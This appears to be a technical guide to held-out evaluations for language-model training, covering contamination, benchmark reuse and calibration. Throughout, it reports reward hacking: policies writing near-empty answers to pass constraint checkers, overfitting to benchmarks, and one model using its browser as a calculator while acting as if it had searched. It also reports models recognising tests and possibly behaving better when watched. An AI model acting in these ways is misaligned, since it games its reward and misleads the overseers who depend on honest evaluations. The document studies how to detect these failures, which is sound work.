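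Exact answers, programs that check a result, and human experts are less likely to share the bias of a language-model judge. Open-ended tasks may still require such a judge, and developers should then compare its judgements with people's. Lambert and colleagues did this when they built HREF, a test of general instruction following. They collected four human judgements on each pair of answers, drawn from 16 models, and chose the scoring method for each type of task by how well it matched the majority. For fact checking and some question answering, measuring similarity to a human-written answer worked better than asking a judge. The final method agreed with people 69% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

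Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried an easier form of separation in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against one reward model and used the other only to score the results. The two scores rose together at first and then diverged, with the reward model used in training giving the higher score.

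A gap like this is good evidence that the policy is exploiting quirks of one reward model. The absence of a gap is much weaker evidence that the policy isn't reward hacking, because both models learned from the same pool of annotators. If the annotators liked long answers, both models will reward length, and no gap will appear when the policy exploits this. The split also halves the data behind the training reward, though the effect may be small. Under the √(log M) law of Aouad and colleagues, going from 100,000 comparisons to 50,000 lowers the best attainable gain by about 3%.

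### What the unseen suite for Tülu 3 showed

Tülu 3 is old by now, but few developers have published such a direct comparison between the evaluations they used during development and the ones they kept back. Lambert and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 base models in three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They also set aside a suite of seven benchmarks, which the team ran "only at the end of development", according to Dasigi's talk on the project, *Open General-purpose Language Model Adaptation* (2025).

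The table shows how many percentage points scores changed between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the final model. Each skill has one development benchmark and one unseen benchmark.

| Skill (development / unseen benchmark) | 8B, development | 8B, unseen | 70B, development | 70B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU / GPQA) | +2.3 | +3.8 | +4.2 | +4.7 |
| Reasoning (BBH / AGIEval) | −1.9 | +3.1 | −0.7 | +1.8 |
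| Mathematics (MATH / DeepMind Mathematics) | +12.2 | +3.1 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
| Coding (HumanEval / BigCodeBench) | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.5 | +9.4 |
| Instructions (IFEval / IFEval-OOD) | +9.6 | +6.7 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Average | +3.9 | +2.5 | +2.6 | +3.4 |

On average, the gains carried over to the unseen tests. Lambert and colleagues conclude that their training generalises well, which seems fair, but the averages hide large differences between tests and between models. The unseen coding test has only 148 problems, so the 70B model gained 9.4 points by solving 32 problems instead of 18, while the 8B model fell from 17 to 11. Without the coding test, the 70B model's average gain on unseen tests would be 1.9 points.

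The 70B model gained 9.3 points on MATH and almost nothing on DeepMind Mathematics. Lambert and colleagues think their choices overfitted somewhat to MATH, mainly in formatting. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the models had learned to use it even when not asked. On DeepMind Mathematics, this often disrupted their reasoning and also caused errors in the program that extracts the final answer. Marking errors therefore account for some of the missing gain, and developers could find them by reading the answers marked wrong.

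The clearest overfitting appeared when the researchers left out one source of training data at a time. One source was "persona" data, problems and solutions that language models had written from the viewpoint of many invented people. It included about 30,000 instruction-following examples covering the same 25 types of constraint as IFEval, the development benchmark. After supervised fine-tuning, the 8B model scored 72.8 on IFEval with the persona data and 53.6 without it. This 19-point gain did not carry over to IFEval-OOD, which the team wrote to test 52 other constraints. The model scored 17.6 on that benchmark with the persona data and 18.0 without it.

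Dasigi also compares finished models from different developers. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 88.0 on IFEval and 34.5 on IFEval-OOD, and Tülu 3 70B scored 83.2 and 27.8. He suggests that much of the field's progress on IFEval may be overfitting. The score gaps are weaker evidence than the persona experiment because the new constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, may be harder. IFBench, a later benchmark, also tests unfamiliar constraints.

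### How Olmo 3 kept four benchmarks apart

Ai2 later used a similar design for Olmo 3, another open family, when developing the base model from which it then trained chat and reasoning versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of 43 tasks for guiding development decisions and four held-out benchmarks: MMLU Pro for knowledge, DeepMind Mathematics, LBPP for programming, and BBH for reasoning. The team did not run the held-out benchmarks on Olmo 3 until after its release, so the results could not have influenced even the decision to release it.

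On HumanEval, a development benchmark for programming, the Olmo 3 32B base model scored 65.8 and Qwen 2.5 32B scored 65.6. On the held-out LBPP, Olmo 3 scored 21.8 and Qwen scored 40.3. This could mean the developers' choices suited HumanEval specifically, since they had picked some of the training data by its effect on HumanEval scores. But Qwen's training data is not public, so its score on either test may be inflated, and Olmo 3 stayed ahead of Gemma 3 27B on both tests. Comparing two versions of one's own model avoids most of this doubt.

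A benchmark is held out only from a particular set of choices, so developers should record which ones. BBH was held out for the Olmo 3 base model, but it was in Tülu 3's development suite and is in the suite for Olmo 3's chat and reasoning models. GPQA and AGIEval were unseen for Tülu 3 but were later added to that Olmo 3 suite.

### Choosing and cleaning the items

Developers should first list what the run is supposed to improve and what it might damage, then add any exploit they suspect from reading outputs. Possible damage is easy to leave out. Tülu 3, for example, had no unseen safety test, although the 8B model's average on the development safety tests fell from 93.1 after supervised fine-tuning to 87.2 and then 85.5 in the later stages.

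A held-out benchmark is also more useful if it measures roughly the same skill as its development counterpart. Ettinger and colleagues collected 23,000 benchmark results from 70 existing models and grouped the tasks that ranked the models similarly. Evaluators could use the same data to pair a development benchmark with a held-out one. If two tests gave similar results for dozens of older models but give different results for the new policy, the difference is stronger evidence of reward hacking.

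Some benchmarks are too noisy to be useful. The Olmo team ran candidate benchmarks on the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model, where real ability should hardly change, and compared the variation in scores with the differences between models. They dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to swing between favouring yes and favouring no.

The next step, often called decontamination, is to remove overlap between the suite and the training data. Lambert and colleagues compared every test prompt with the training prompts. They counted a token in a test prompt as matched if it belonged to an eight-token run that also occurred in a given training prompt. They considered the two prompts to overlap if more than half of the test prompt's tokens matched.

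For example, if a copy of a 40-token mathematics problem differs only at tokens 10 and 25, it still shares runs of 9, 14 and 15 tokens with the original. The eight-token rule therefore matches 38 of the 40 tokens and finds the copy, while a search for identical prompts would miss it. The rule misses a thorough paraphrase, which has no long runs in common with the original. Comparing meanings with a language model could in principle find paraphrases, but the researchers had trouble distinguishing them from different problems on the same topic.

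The Tülu team treated a dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the items in any evaluation. They removed every dataset contaminated with the unseen suite. For the development suite, they sometimes removed only the matching examples, because losing the whole dataset would have hurt the model. This removed 11.3% of one mathematics dataset.

The tool also needs testing. Ettinger and colleagues report that their first version failed to remove copies of SQuAD, a reading test, because of a bug in preparing the text. It also mishandled DROP, whose short questions refer to long passages. They fixed this by matching questions, answers and passages separately. A simple check is to plant 50 test items, some lightly edited, in a copy of the training data and count how many the tool finds.

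Overlap tools don't remove training data that only resembles the benchmark. Olmo 3's developers generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 training examples that accompany MATH. In a small trial, adding this data raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. This is legitimate, since the training examples are meant to be trained on, but it makes MATH a poor test of whether mathematical ability has improved in general, and developers need a different kind of problem to test that.

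Someone then has to audit the items. Experts had checked SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI still found that many of its tests rejected correct solutions. Older models are useful for auditing because running them reveals nothing about the new policy. The Tülu team refined its DeepMind Mathematics prompt by reading the outputs of models that predated Tülu 3. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 21.2 with worked examples in a format meant for base models and 54.7 with clear instructions. Extracting answers more flexibly raised some MATH scores by up to 10 points. Differences this large could easily hide reward hacking or be mistaken for it, so developers should settle the prompts and the marking before they test the policy.

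### Access, dates and retirement

The people who run the training should not have access to the test items. A colleague outside the team can hold them, run the suite on request, report only the overall scores, and log every request. The items should also stay out of shared folders and chat logs that might later become training data. Public benchmarks can't be protected this way, so a suite needs at least some private items.

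The team should decide in advance when to run the suite, on which checkpoints, and what each result would mean. For instance, they might agree to run it once halfway through training and once at the end, and to delay release if the reward has risen while factual accuracy has dropped by more than 3 points. Without a plan, they will be tempted to rerun the suite after a disappointing result or to explain the result away.

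A team that runs the suite only at the end of training discovers failures after it has paid for the whole run. One solution is to divide 2,000 items at random into four batches of 500 and open one at each scheduled date. If a result leads to a change in the training, that batch becomes part of the development suite, and the unopened batches remain unused. Each batch gives a less precise estimate than the full set, with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points instead of 1.1.

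### How reuse spoils a held-out suite

Luck alone can make a reused test misleading. Suppose there are 20 equally good checkpoints, each of which would get half of all possible questions right. On a test of 500 items, the standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 2.2 percentage points

The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve averages 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The highest-scoring checkpoint therefore looks about 4.2 points better than it is.

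Checkpoints from the same run tend to get the same items right, so their errors are not independent. Shared luck raises or lowers all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which checkpoint ranks first. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

| Checkpoints compared | Excess with independent errors | Excess with a correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
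| 2 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 2.8 |

Testing the winner once on fresh items removes this excess from its score. A larger test also reduces the excess, but halving it takes four times as many items.

The damage can be much worse if each new attempt builds on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015), a paper on machine-learning competitions, describes an attack that needs no skill at the task. Suppose an attacker submits 200 sheets of random answers to 500 yes-or-no questions. About 100 sheets will score above 50% by luck. The attacker then answers each question by a majority vote of those 100. Each of them agrees with the correct answer about 51.8% of the time, so the majority is right on about 64% of the questions, though it would be right only half the time on new ones.

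A team that tries 200 small changes to a language model and keeps those that raise a benchmark score is unintentionally doing something similar, although some of the changes will be real improvements. Repeated selection also favours changes that exploit flaws in the benchmark's scoring, which fresh items scored the same way would not expose.

Blum and Hardt propose publishing a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, so that small lucky gains give the competitor no information. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues describe a related method in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), in which a program holds the hidden items and compares the development score with the held-out score. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the program reports the held-out score with a little random noise added. Otherwise, it reports only the development score. Developers therefore learn about the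 hidden items mainly when they have overfitted.

This method assumes that the development and held-out items come from the same source, so it only keeps old and new prompts separate. It also works best with more items than most language-model benchmarks have. For a small team, a log of requests and a supply of unopened batches are probably more practical.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a secret suite can give misleading results if the policy detects that it is being tested. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 reasoned about how it would be graded in 48% of samples and showed awareness of an alignment test in 14%. Apollo Research could not rule out that the model behaved better in these evaluations than it would elsewhere.

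Training may strengthen this tendency. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, compares an early and a late checkpoint from one large reinforcement-learning run. Awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. If a policy also behaves better when it suspects a test, its held-out scores could improve between checkpoints while its behaviour with users stays the same.

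Prompts from real use give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI replays past conversations using a new model before releasing it. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and other models search the replies for known and new kinds of misbehaviour. After releasing the model, OpenAI repeats the measurement on real conversations to see how well the replays had predicted its misbehaviour.

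To measure test recognition, they asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation. They also counted how often the model that wrote the replies reasoned about oversight, such as how someone would grade its answer.

| Source of the conversations | Classified as an evaluation | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
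| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 29% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76% |

The classifier relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted, as the AIME figures show. Recognition may not matter much for a mathematics test with exact answers, because the model still has to solve the problem. It matters more for tests of honesty or reward hacking, where a model can get a good result by behaving well only during the test.

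The researchers also found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have revealed a real case of reward hacking before release. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, which they call calculator hacking. This finding was made in hindsight and covers one fairly common behaviour, so it is only limited evidence that the audit would find others.

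Across several releases, the rate of a given kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, and overall those forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change.

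The largest error was for calculator hacking, where the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers blame this mainly on differences between the replay system and the real product. They could check this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced the real rate. Anyone building such a suite should run the same check with a model already in use, especially if the suspected exploit involves tools.

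Developers need to sample many replies to detect rare behaviour. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 35 of every 100,000 replies, they need about 8,500 replies. If it occurs in 1.7 of every 100,000, they need about 176,000. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical limit of its experiments at 1 in 200,000 messages and recommends targeted tests for anything rarer.

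Teams without users of their own can try public conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat is also a popular source of training data (Tülu 3 trained on 100,000 of its prompts), so developers need to check for overlap before using it as a held-out suite. Private conversations can overlap with training data too, so a company that trains on its users' conversations could set a cut-off date and keep everything after it for evaluation.

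## Held-out tests of instruction following

A model can score clearly higher on a held-out test while getting worse, if the test and the training reward leave out the same part of the task. This happened in research on instruction following, where the researchers kept a set of prompts and 58 kinds of instruction out of training. The trained policy did much better on them than before, but it had also learned to write answers that obeyed every instruction about form and said very little.

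### Constraints that a program can check

Many prompts combine a request, such as explaining how vaccines work, with a constraint on the form of the answer, such as using no commas. People may disagree about whether the explanation is good, but a short program can reliably check for commas. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in IFEval, which has 25 templates for checkable constraints, most with blanks to fill in. One sets how many times a given word must appear, another requires a certain number of bullet points, and another bans capital letters.

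IFEval attaches one to three constraints to each of its 541 prompts. Randomly combined constraints can be impossible to satisfy together, such as writing five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. Zhou and colleagues therefore used a language model to remove illogical prompts and reword the rest, then checked every prompt by hand.

An answer passes the strict score only if it satisfies every constraint without any edits. The loose score also checks the answer with its asterisks, first line, last line, or any combination of these removed, and counts a constraint as met if any of the eight versions satisfies it. An answer can then pass despite an opening like "Sure, here it is:", but so can one that breaks a word limit. Neither score checks whether the answer is on topic, so a comma-free page about gardening would pass a prompt about vaccines whose only constraint was to avoid commas.

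By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argued that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 templates. They released IFBench in July 2025 to test this. It has 58 new constraints, some suggested by language model users and others written to test skills such as counting and copying. For example, an answer may have to contain two statements for every question, or end each sentence with an emoji.

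The researchers attached most of these constraints to unreleased WildChat conversations, which other developers could not have trained on. Annotators checked that each constraint suited its prompt. The benchmark has 300 prompts. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

Pyatkin and colleagues also wrote 29 separate constraints for training, called IFTrain. For a policy trained on these and on IFEval's templates, the prompts and constraints in IFBench are new, but the scoring method is the same as in training. A program checks whether the answer meets the constraint and does not assess the answer's quality.

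### What training on the checks did

The researchers took requests from the Tülu 3 training data, attached several constraints to each, and rewarded the policy for every constraint it satisfied. One of the models they started from was Tülu 3 8B after direct preference optimisation. The table shows its scores before and after this training.

| Test | What it scores | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
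| IFEval | Constraints with templates used in training | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | Constraints that training never used | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | A judge's preference between whole answers | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | Answers to school mathematics problems | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | Answers to knowledge questions | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH | Answers to reasoning problems | 68.7 | 68.9 |

The IFEval gain would prove little by itself, because the policy had trained on IFEval's templates. The IFBench gain is much better evidence. The policy passed about 57 more of the 300 prompts, a gain of about 19 points. *ComplexIF* (2026) puts the 95% margin of error for an IFBench score near 45% at about 5.6 points, so chance can't explain the gain. The policy had learned something that worked on unfamiliar constraints, whereas the IFEval gain from Tülu 3's persona data came from memorisation.

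The policy's AlpacaEval score, however, fell by 12.2 points, more than a third of its starting value. Pyatkin and colleagues say that the training "slightly harms" such evaluations, which seems too mild. AlpacaEval's prompts are ordinary requests with no added constraints, so the policy had become worse at answering even these. Its scores for mathematics, knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 2.3 points, so it had not lost its abilities in general. A team that ran only IFEval and IFBench would have concluded that the training had succeeded.

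Reading the outputs shows that the policy neglected the task itself. One prompt asked how a flower shop should price its pots to earn the most, and added that the answer must contain certain keywords, run to at least 972 words and highlight at least six sections. The policy wrote the keywords in bold over and over instead of solving the problem. The checkers had counted correctly, but the reward didn't measure whether the response answered the pricing question.

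Pyatkin and colleagues then added a reward model to the training. An output that had earned reward for its constraints gained an extra point if the reward model scored it above 7 and lost half a point otherwise. The AlpacaEval score was 31.6, close to its starting value, but the IFBench score was only 30. This run used fewer outputs per prompt, so the comparison isn't exact, but most of the gain on unseen constraints seems to have disappeared along with the drop in AlpacaEval.

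Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) saw the same problem in *LIFT* when they trained a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, on IFTrain. By step 180, its IFBench score had risen from 27 to 43, and the median length of its answers to validation prompts had fallen from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390 it was 18 words. Some outputs with high rewards contained only the words that the constraint required. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, two benchmarks that also score content, fell by only 1.8 and 0.8 points at step 180, so a plot of answer length would have given a clearer warning.

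### Constraint scores up, answers down

In October 2026, Yoon, Seo and colleagues measured the damage more directly in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They trained models in five settings: Tülu 3 8B, and two Qwen3 models (1.7 and 4 billion parameters), each with and without written reasoning for the Qwen3 models. The training data, from Pyatkin and colleagues, contained 95,373 prompts with up to five constraints each.

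A program then checked whether each IFBench answer met the constraints, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10 how well the answer dealt with the request. Averaged over the five settings, constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. Quality fell in every setting, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96.

The answers also shrank. Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning wrote 485 tokens on average before training and 152 after. A short answer makes many constraints easier to satisfy. Suppose a constraint applies to every word, and the policy breaks it on 1% of words, independently. The chance of passing with n words is

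P(pass) = 0.99ⁿ

A 300-word answer passes about 5% of the time, and a 20-word answer about 82%. Writing less works even on constraints that training never used, so part of the gain on IFBench may come from this shortcut. Constraints on individual words fit this explanation well. In the study by Yoon and colleagues, they showed the largest rise in satisfaction and the largest fall in quality. In the earlier Tülu run, the score on them rose from 7.0 to 48.1.

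Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in released models. They compared three pairs of Olmo 3 models from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In every pair, the later model satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. The reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so the constraint reward may not be the only cause.

Yoon and colleagues also tested frontier models from several companies, averaging the ratings of three judges. On one request, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a proper explanation that scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This met the constraint but scored 2.00 for quality. All the models did well on the requests alone, but those that satisfied the most constraints lost the most quality when a constraint was added. Differences between companies' models could have many causes, so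 this is weaker evidence than the Olmo 3 pairs. The result still matters to anyone choosing a model, because Artificial Analysis, a widely used site for comparing models, measures instruction following by IFBench's constraint scores alone.

### Finding the damage in a training run

Developers can look for this with the prompts they already have. They should score how well the response answers the request separately from whether it obeys the constraint, and show the judge the request without the constraint so that obeying it can't earn a better rating. The judge prompt written by Pyatkin and colleagues, which Yoon and colleagues reused, still includes the phrase "how well it conforms to the constraints", which anyone copying the method should delete.

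A constraint can make answers worse by itself, so a low rating does not prove that training caused the damage. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added trivial constraints, such as a ban on commas, to 40 requests and tested seven chat models without training them on constraints. GPT-4o rated every model's answers as less comprehensive with the constraints, by 17% to 48%.

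Developers therefore need to compare each answer with the same model's answer when the prompt sets no constraint, and to do this for both the baseline checkpoint and the current one. Invented ratings might look like this:

| | Request alone | With constraint | Cost of the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline checkpoint | 8.0 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Current checkpoint | 7.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The quality of constrained answers has fallen by 3.0 points. Answers to the request alone have fallen by 0.5, so the policy is slightly worse at everything, and the remaining 2.5 points come from a wider gap between answers with and without the constraint. Developers who looked only at the current checkpoint would blame training for the whole 4.0-point gap, though 1.5 points of it were there from the start.

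The judge should also compare the two answers side by side, in random order. With Llama-3.1-8B, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found a quality drop of 3.5% when the judge rated answers one at a time and 23.4% when the same judge compared them in pairs. Some of that gap may arise because the separate ratings combined four qualities, while the 23.4% refers to comprehensiveness. But without a fuller answer for comparison, a judge can also miss what a short, tidy answer leaves out.

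The next step is to sort the prompts by whether the answer passed the constraint check before and after training. The rise in the constraint score comes from answers that changed from fail to pass, minus any that changed from pass to fail, so the newly passing answers are the ones to read. The Tülu run must have had at least about 57 of them, few enough to read in one session.

Yoon and colleagues found that quality on these items fell by 2.05 points on average. One prompt asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. The starting model defined all four but left out the marker, so it failed. The trained model wrote the marker and the four names without any definitions, and passed. Its answer was rated 1 for quality, and the starting model's was rated 5.

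Answers that passed both before and after training add nothing to the gain, but they got worse too, by 1.26 points. One prompt asked what a Python function does and said no word could appear more than five times. The starting model explained the function in three sentences and passed. The trained model answered only "config" and also passed.

### Putting the answer back into the reward

Yoon and colleagues propose a remedy, CALIF, which uses the starting model to compute how likely each answer is given the request alone. CALIF adds a small bonus if this likelihood falls between the values for the starting model's own constrained and unconstrained answers, and cancels the reward if it is higher than both, as it can be for repetitive text. Over the five settings, CALIF kept quality at 4.59 and raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64%, less than half of the gain from constraint checks alone.

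A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute. When the penalty was strong enough to keep Qwen3-1.7B at its original quality of 3.98, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%.

Other researchers have put a check of the content into the reward. Goldstein and colleagues did this with a language-model judge, and the answers did not collapse. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used programs to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model to check softer constraints such as style. Starting from the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3, this training raised the IFEval score from 68.4 to 84.5 and the AlpacaEval score from 7.9 to 22.0. Training on constraints evidently doesn't have to make answers worse, though this model had far more room to improve than the one Pyatkin and colleagues used, and the AlpacaEval score of a second model in *VERIF* fell slightly, from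 16.6 to 15.5.

Developers who put a judge in the reward should not reuse its prompt to measure quality. Yoon and colleagues trained one version of Tülu 3 with a judge reward based on the same prompt as their quality ratings. That version got a higher quality rating than the CALIF version (5.43 against 5.23) but scored lower on all nine measures from three other benchmarks.

### When the constraint conflicts with the answer

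Some constraints make a good answer nearly impossible. If each word has to start with the next letter of the alphabet, any one-sentence summary will be poor, and a lower quality rating may only reflect that the policy followed the constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues, who discuss this example, checked samples by hand to avoid prompts where a model could satisfy either the request or the constraint but not both.

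The list of constraints includes a few that forbid an answer. One tells the model to output only a given sentence and ignore all other requests, and another tells it to repeat the request with one word changed and not answer it. A model that obeys either instruction perfectly would deserve the lowest quality rating, so developers should leave such prompts out of the quality average.

Yoon and colleagues compare models on the same prompts with the same constraints, which removes only part of the problem, because a starting model that ignores the constraint avoids any loss of quality from following it. The answers that passed both times are stronger evidence. The starting model had already satisfied those constraints with answers that were 1.26 points better on average, so the constraints did not force the loss. For answers that changed from fail to pass, CALIF lost only 0.28 points instead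 of 2.05. This suggests that the unavoidable loss is small, although CALIF satisfied fewer constraints and perhaps easier ones.

The evaluation also used three benchmarks with rubrics that cover content as well as form. Training on constraint checks alone beat the starting model in 14 of 45 comparisons, and CALIF did so in 40.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also tested the conflict by having three models answer freely and then rewrite the answer to satisfy the constraint. Depending on the model, the rewritten answers were 59% to 96% as long as the free ones, compared with 13% to 52% when the models saw the constraint from the start. The constraints clearly left room for much fuller answers, although length is not the same as quality. Developers could use rewrites from the baseline checkpoint to estimate how good an answer each constraint allows.

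### How far to trust the quality ratings

In both studies of constraint training, language models rated the quality of answers, and they may favour long answers or a particular style. Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate answers with the constraint removed from the prompt, and it rated the starting model's answers higher on both IFEval and IFBench. The fall in AlpacaEval score supports this result on a different set of prompts, but that score also depends on a language model's ratings.

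Yoon and colleagues used three judges for the frontier models but mostly GPT-5.6 Sol for the models they trained. As a further check, they had GPT-5.6 Sol compare answers from the model trained with CALIF with those from a model trained on constraint checks alone. They showed it each pair in both orders and counted a win only if both verdicts agreed. This guards against a preference for whichever answer comes first, but not against the judge's other biases. CALIF won 78.1% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Because both models were trained, the comparison doesn't directly test whether training made the starting model's answers worse. The study reports no human ratings.

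Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had ten people rate 960 pairs of answers without knowing which had been written under a constraint. Their ratings of comprehensiveness were 17%, 27% and 47% lower for the constrained answers from the three models, close to the judges' figures. GPT-4o also listed the factual claims in a sample of unconstrained answers, and only about half of those claims appeared in the constrained versions, so the judges were not just reacting to length. These results come from models without the constraint training, so they support the ratings by Yoon and colleagues only indirectly. Developers can check their own judge by grading 50 of the answers that changed from fail to pass alongside the earlier answers, without knowing which checkpoint wrote each one.

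## Held-out tests of factuality and calibration

Training on preferences can make a policy sound more confident without making it more accurate. Developers can detect this with two kinds of held-out test. Factuality tests measure how many of the policy's claims are true. Calibration tests measure whether its confidence matches its accuracy. If a policy is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

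### Why confident answers earn more reward

Suppose a user asks when a little-known painter was born, and the correct year is 1873. One answer gives 14 March 1871 and names the village. Another says the early 1870s and adds that the exact date needs checking. Only the second is right, but an annotator who doesn't look it up may prefer the first because its detail makes it more persuasive. The reward model will then learn that preference.

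The reward model can't look anything up, so it can penalise a false date only if it has learned the true one. Otherwise, its score depends only on the wording. An exact figure, a firm tone or agreement with the user (as in the GPT-4o release) can therefore earn reward whether or not the claim is true. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a reward favouring length and confidence over accuracy pushes a policy towards detailed fabrications, and that language-model judges make this worse.

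In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models prefer confident answers. They took answers from RewardBench, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models, and made two copies of each. One copy ended with a random high confidence score, from 7 to 10, and the other with a random low one, from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, even when people had rejected the answer. Few real answers end with a confidence score, so developers who run this test on their own scorer should also try ordinary wording, such as changing "I think it was 1871" to "It was 1871".

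### Short questions with one right answer

The easiest claims to check are short answers to factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The researchers kept a question only if a second person, answering independently, gave the same answer as its writer, and at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. A language model grades each new response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

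Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, often because reputable sources disagree. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found further problems, including 119 questions on a single topic, the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. For their 1,000-question replacement, *SimpleQA Verified*, they removed near-duplicates, resolved conflicts between sources, and set acceptable ranges for many numerical answers. Under their marking rules, a response also counts as not attempted if it lists several candidates without choosing one, so a policy can't gain credit by listing guesses.

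Developers should run these tests with web search turned off, because models with search tools score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified. The result then measures the policy's recall, and a product with search may do much better. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a newer set of questions on subjects that many users care about. Wikipedia supports every answer, so a model's wrong answer more likely reflects poor recall than a fact missing from its training data.

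### Why declined answers need their own count

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so declining a question lowers it as much as giving a false answer. The table compares pairs of models on three tests: SimpleQA Verified; AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions from 42 professional and academic topics; and *KGHaluBench* (2026), which checks what models write about people, places and other subjects. Jackson, Keating and colleagues describe the second test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), and their company, Artificial Analysis, publishes results for newer models. Some figures in the table come from subtracting published ones.

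| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% |
| SimpleQA Verified | GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% |
| AA-Omniscience | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| AA-Omniscience | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| KGHaluBench | Gemma-2-9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% |
| KGHaluBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% |

For AA-Omniscience, the last column includes partly correct answers. By accuracy alone, o4-mini beats GPT-5 Mini, although o4-mini gives three times as many wrong answers. The last two models are equally accurate, but one is wrong almost twice as often as the other.

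In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why training tends to favour guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with even a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". A training reward for correct final answers favours guessing in the same way. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a policy that used to decline 40 questions in 100 can gain about 10 percentage points of accuracy by answering those 40 at random.

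The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence target t in the prompt and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the policy has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

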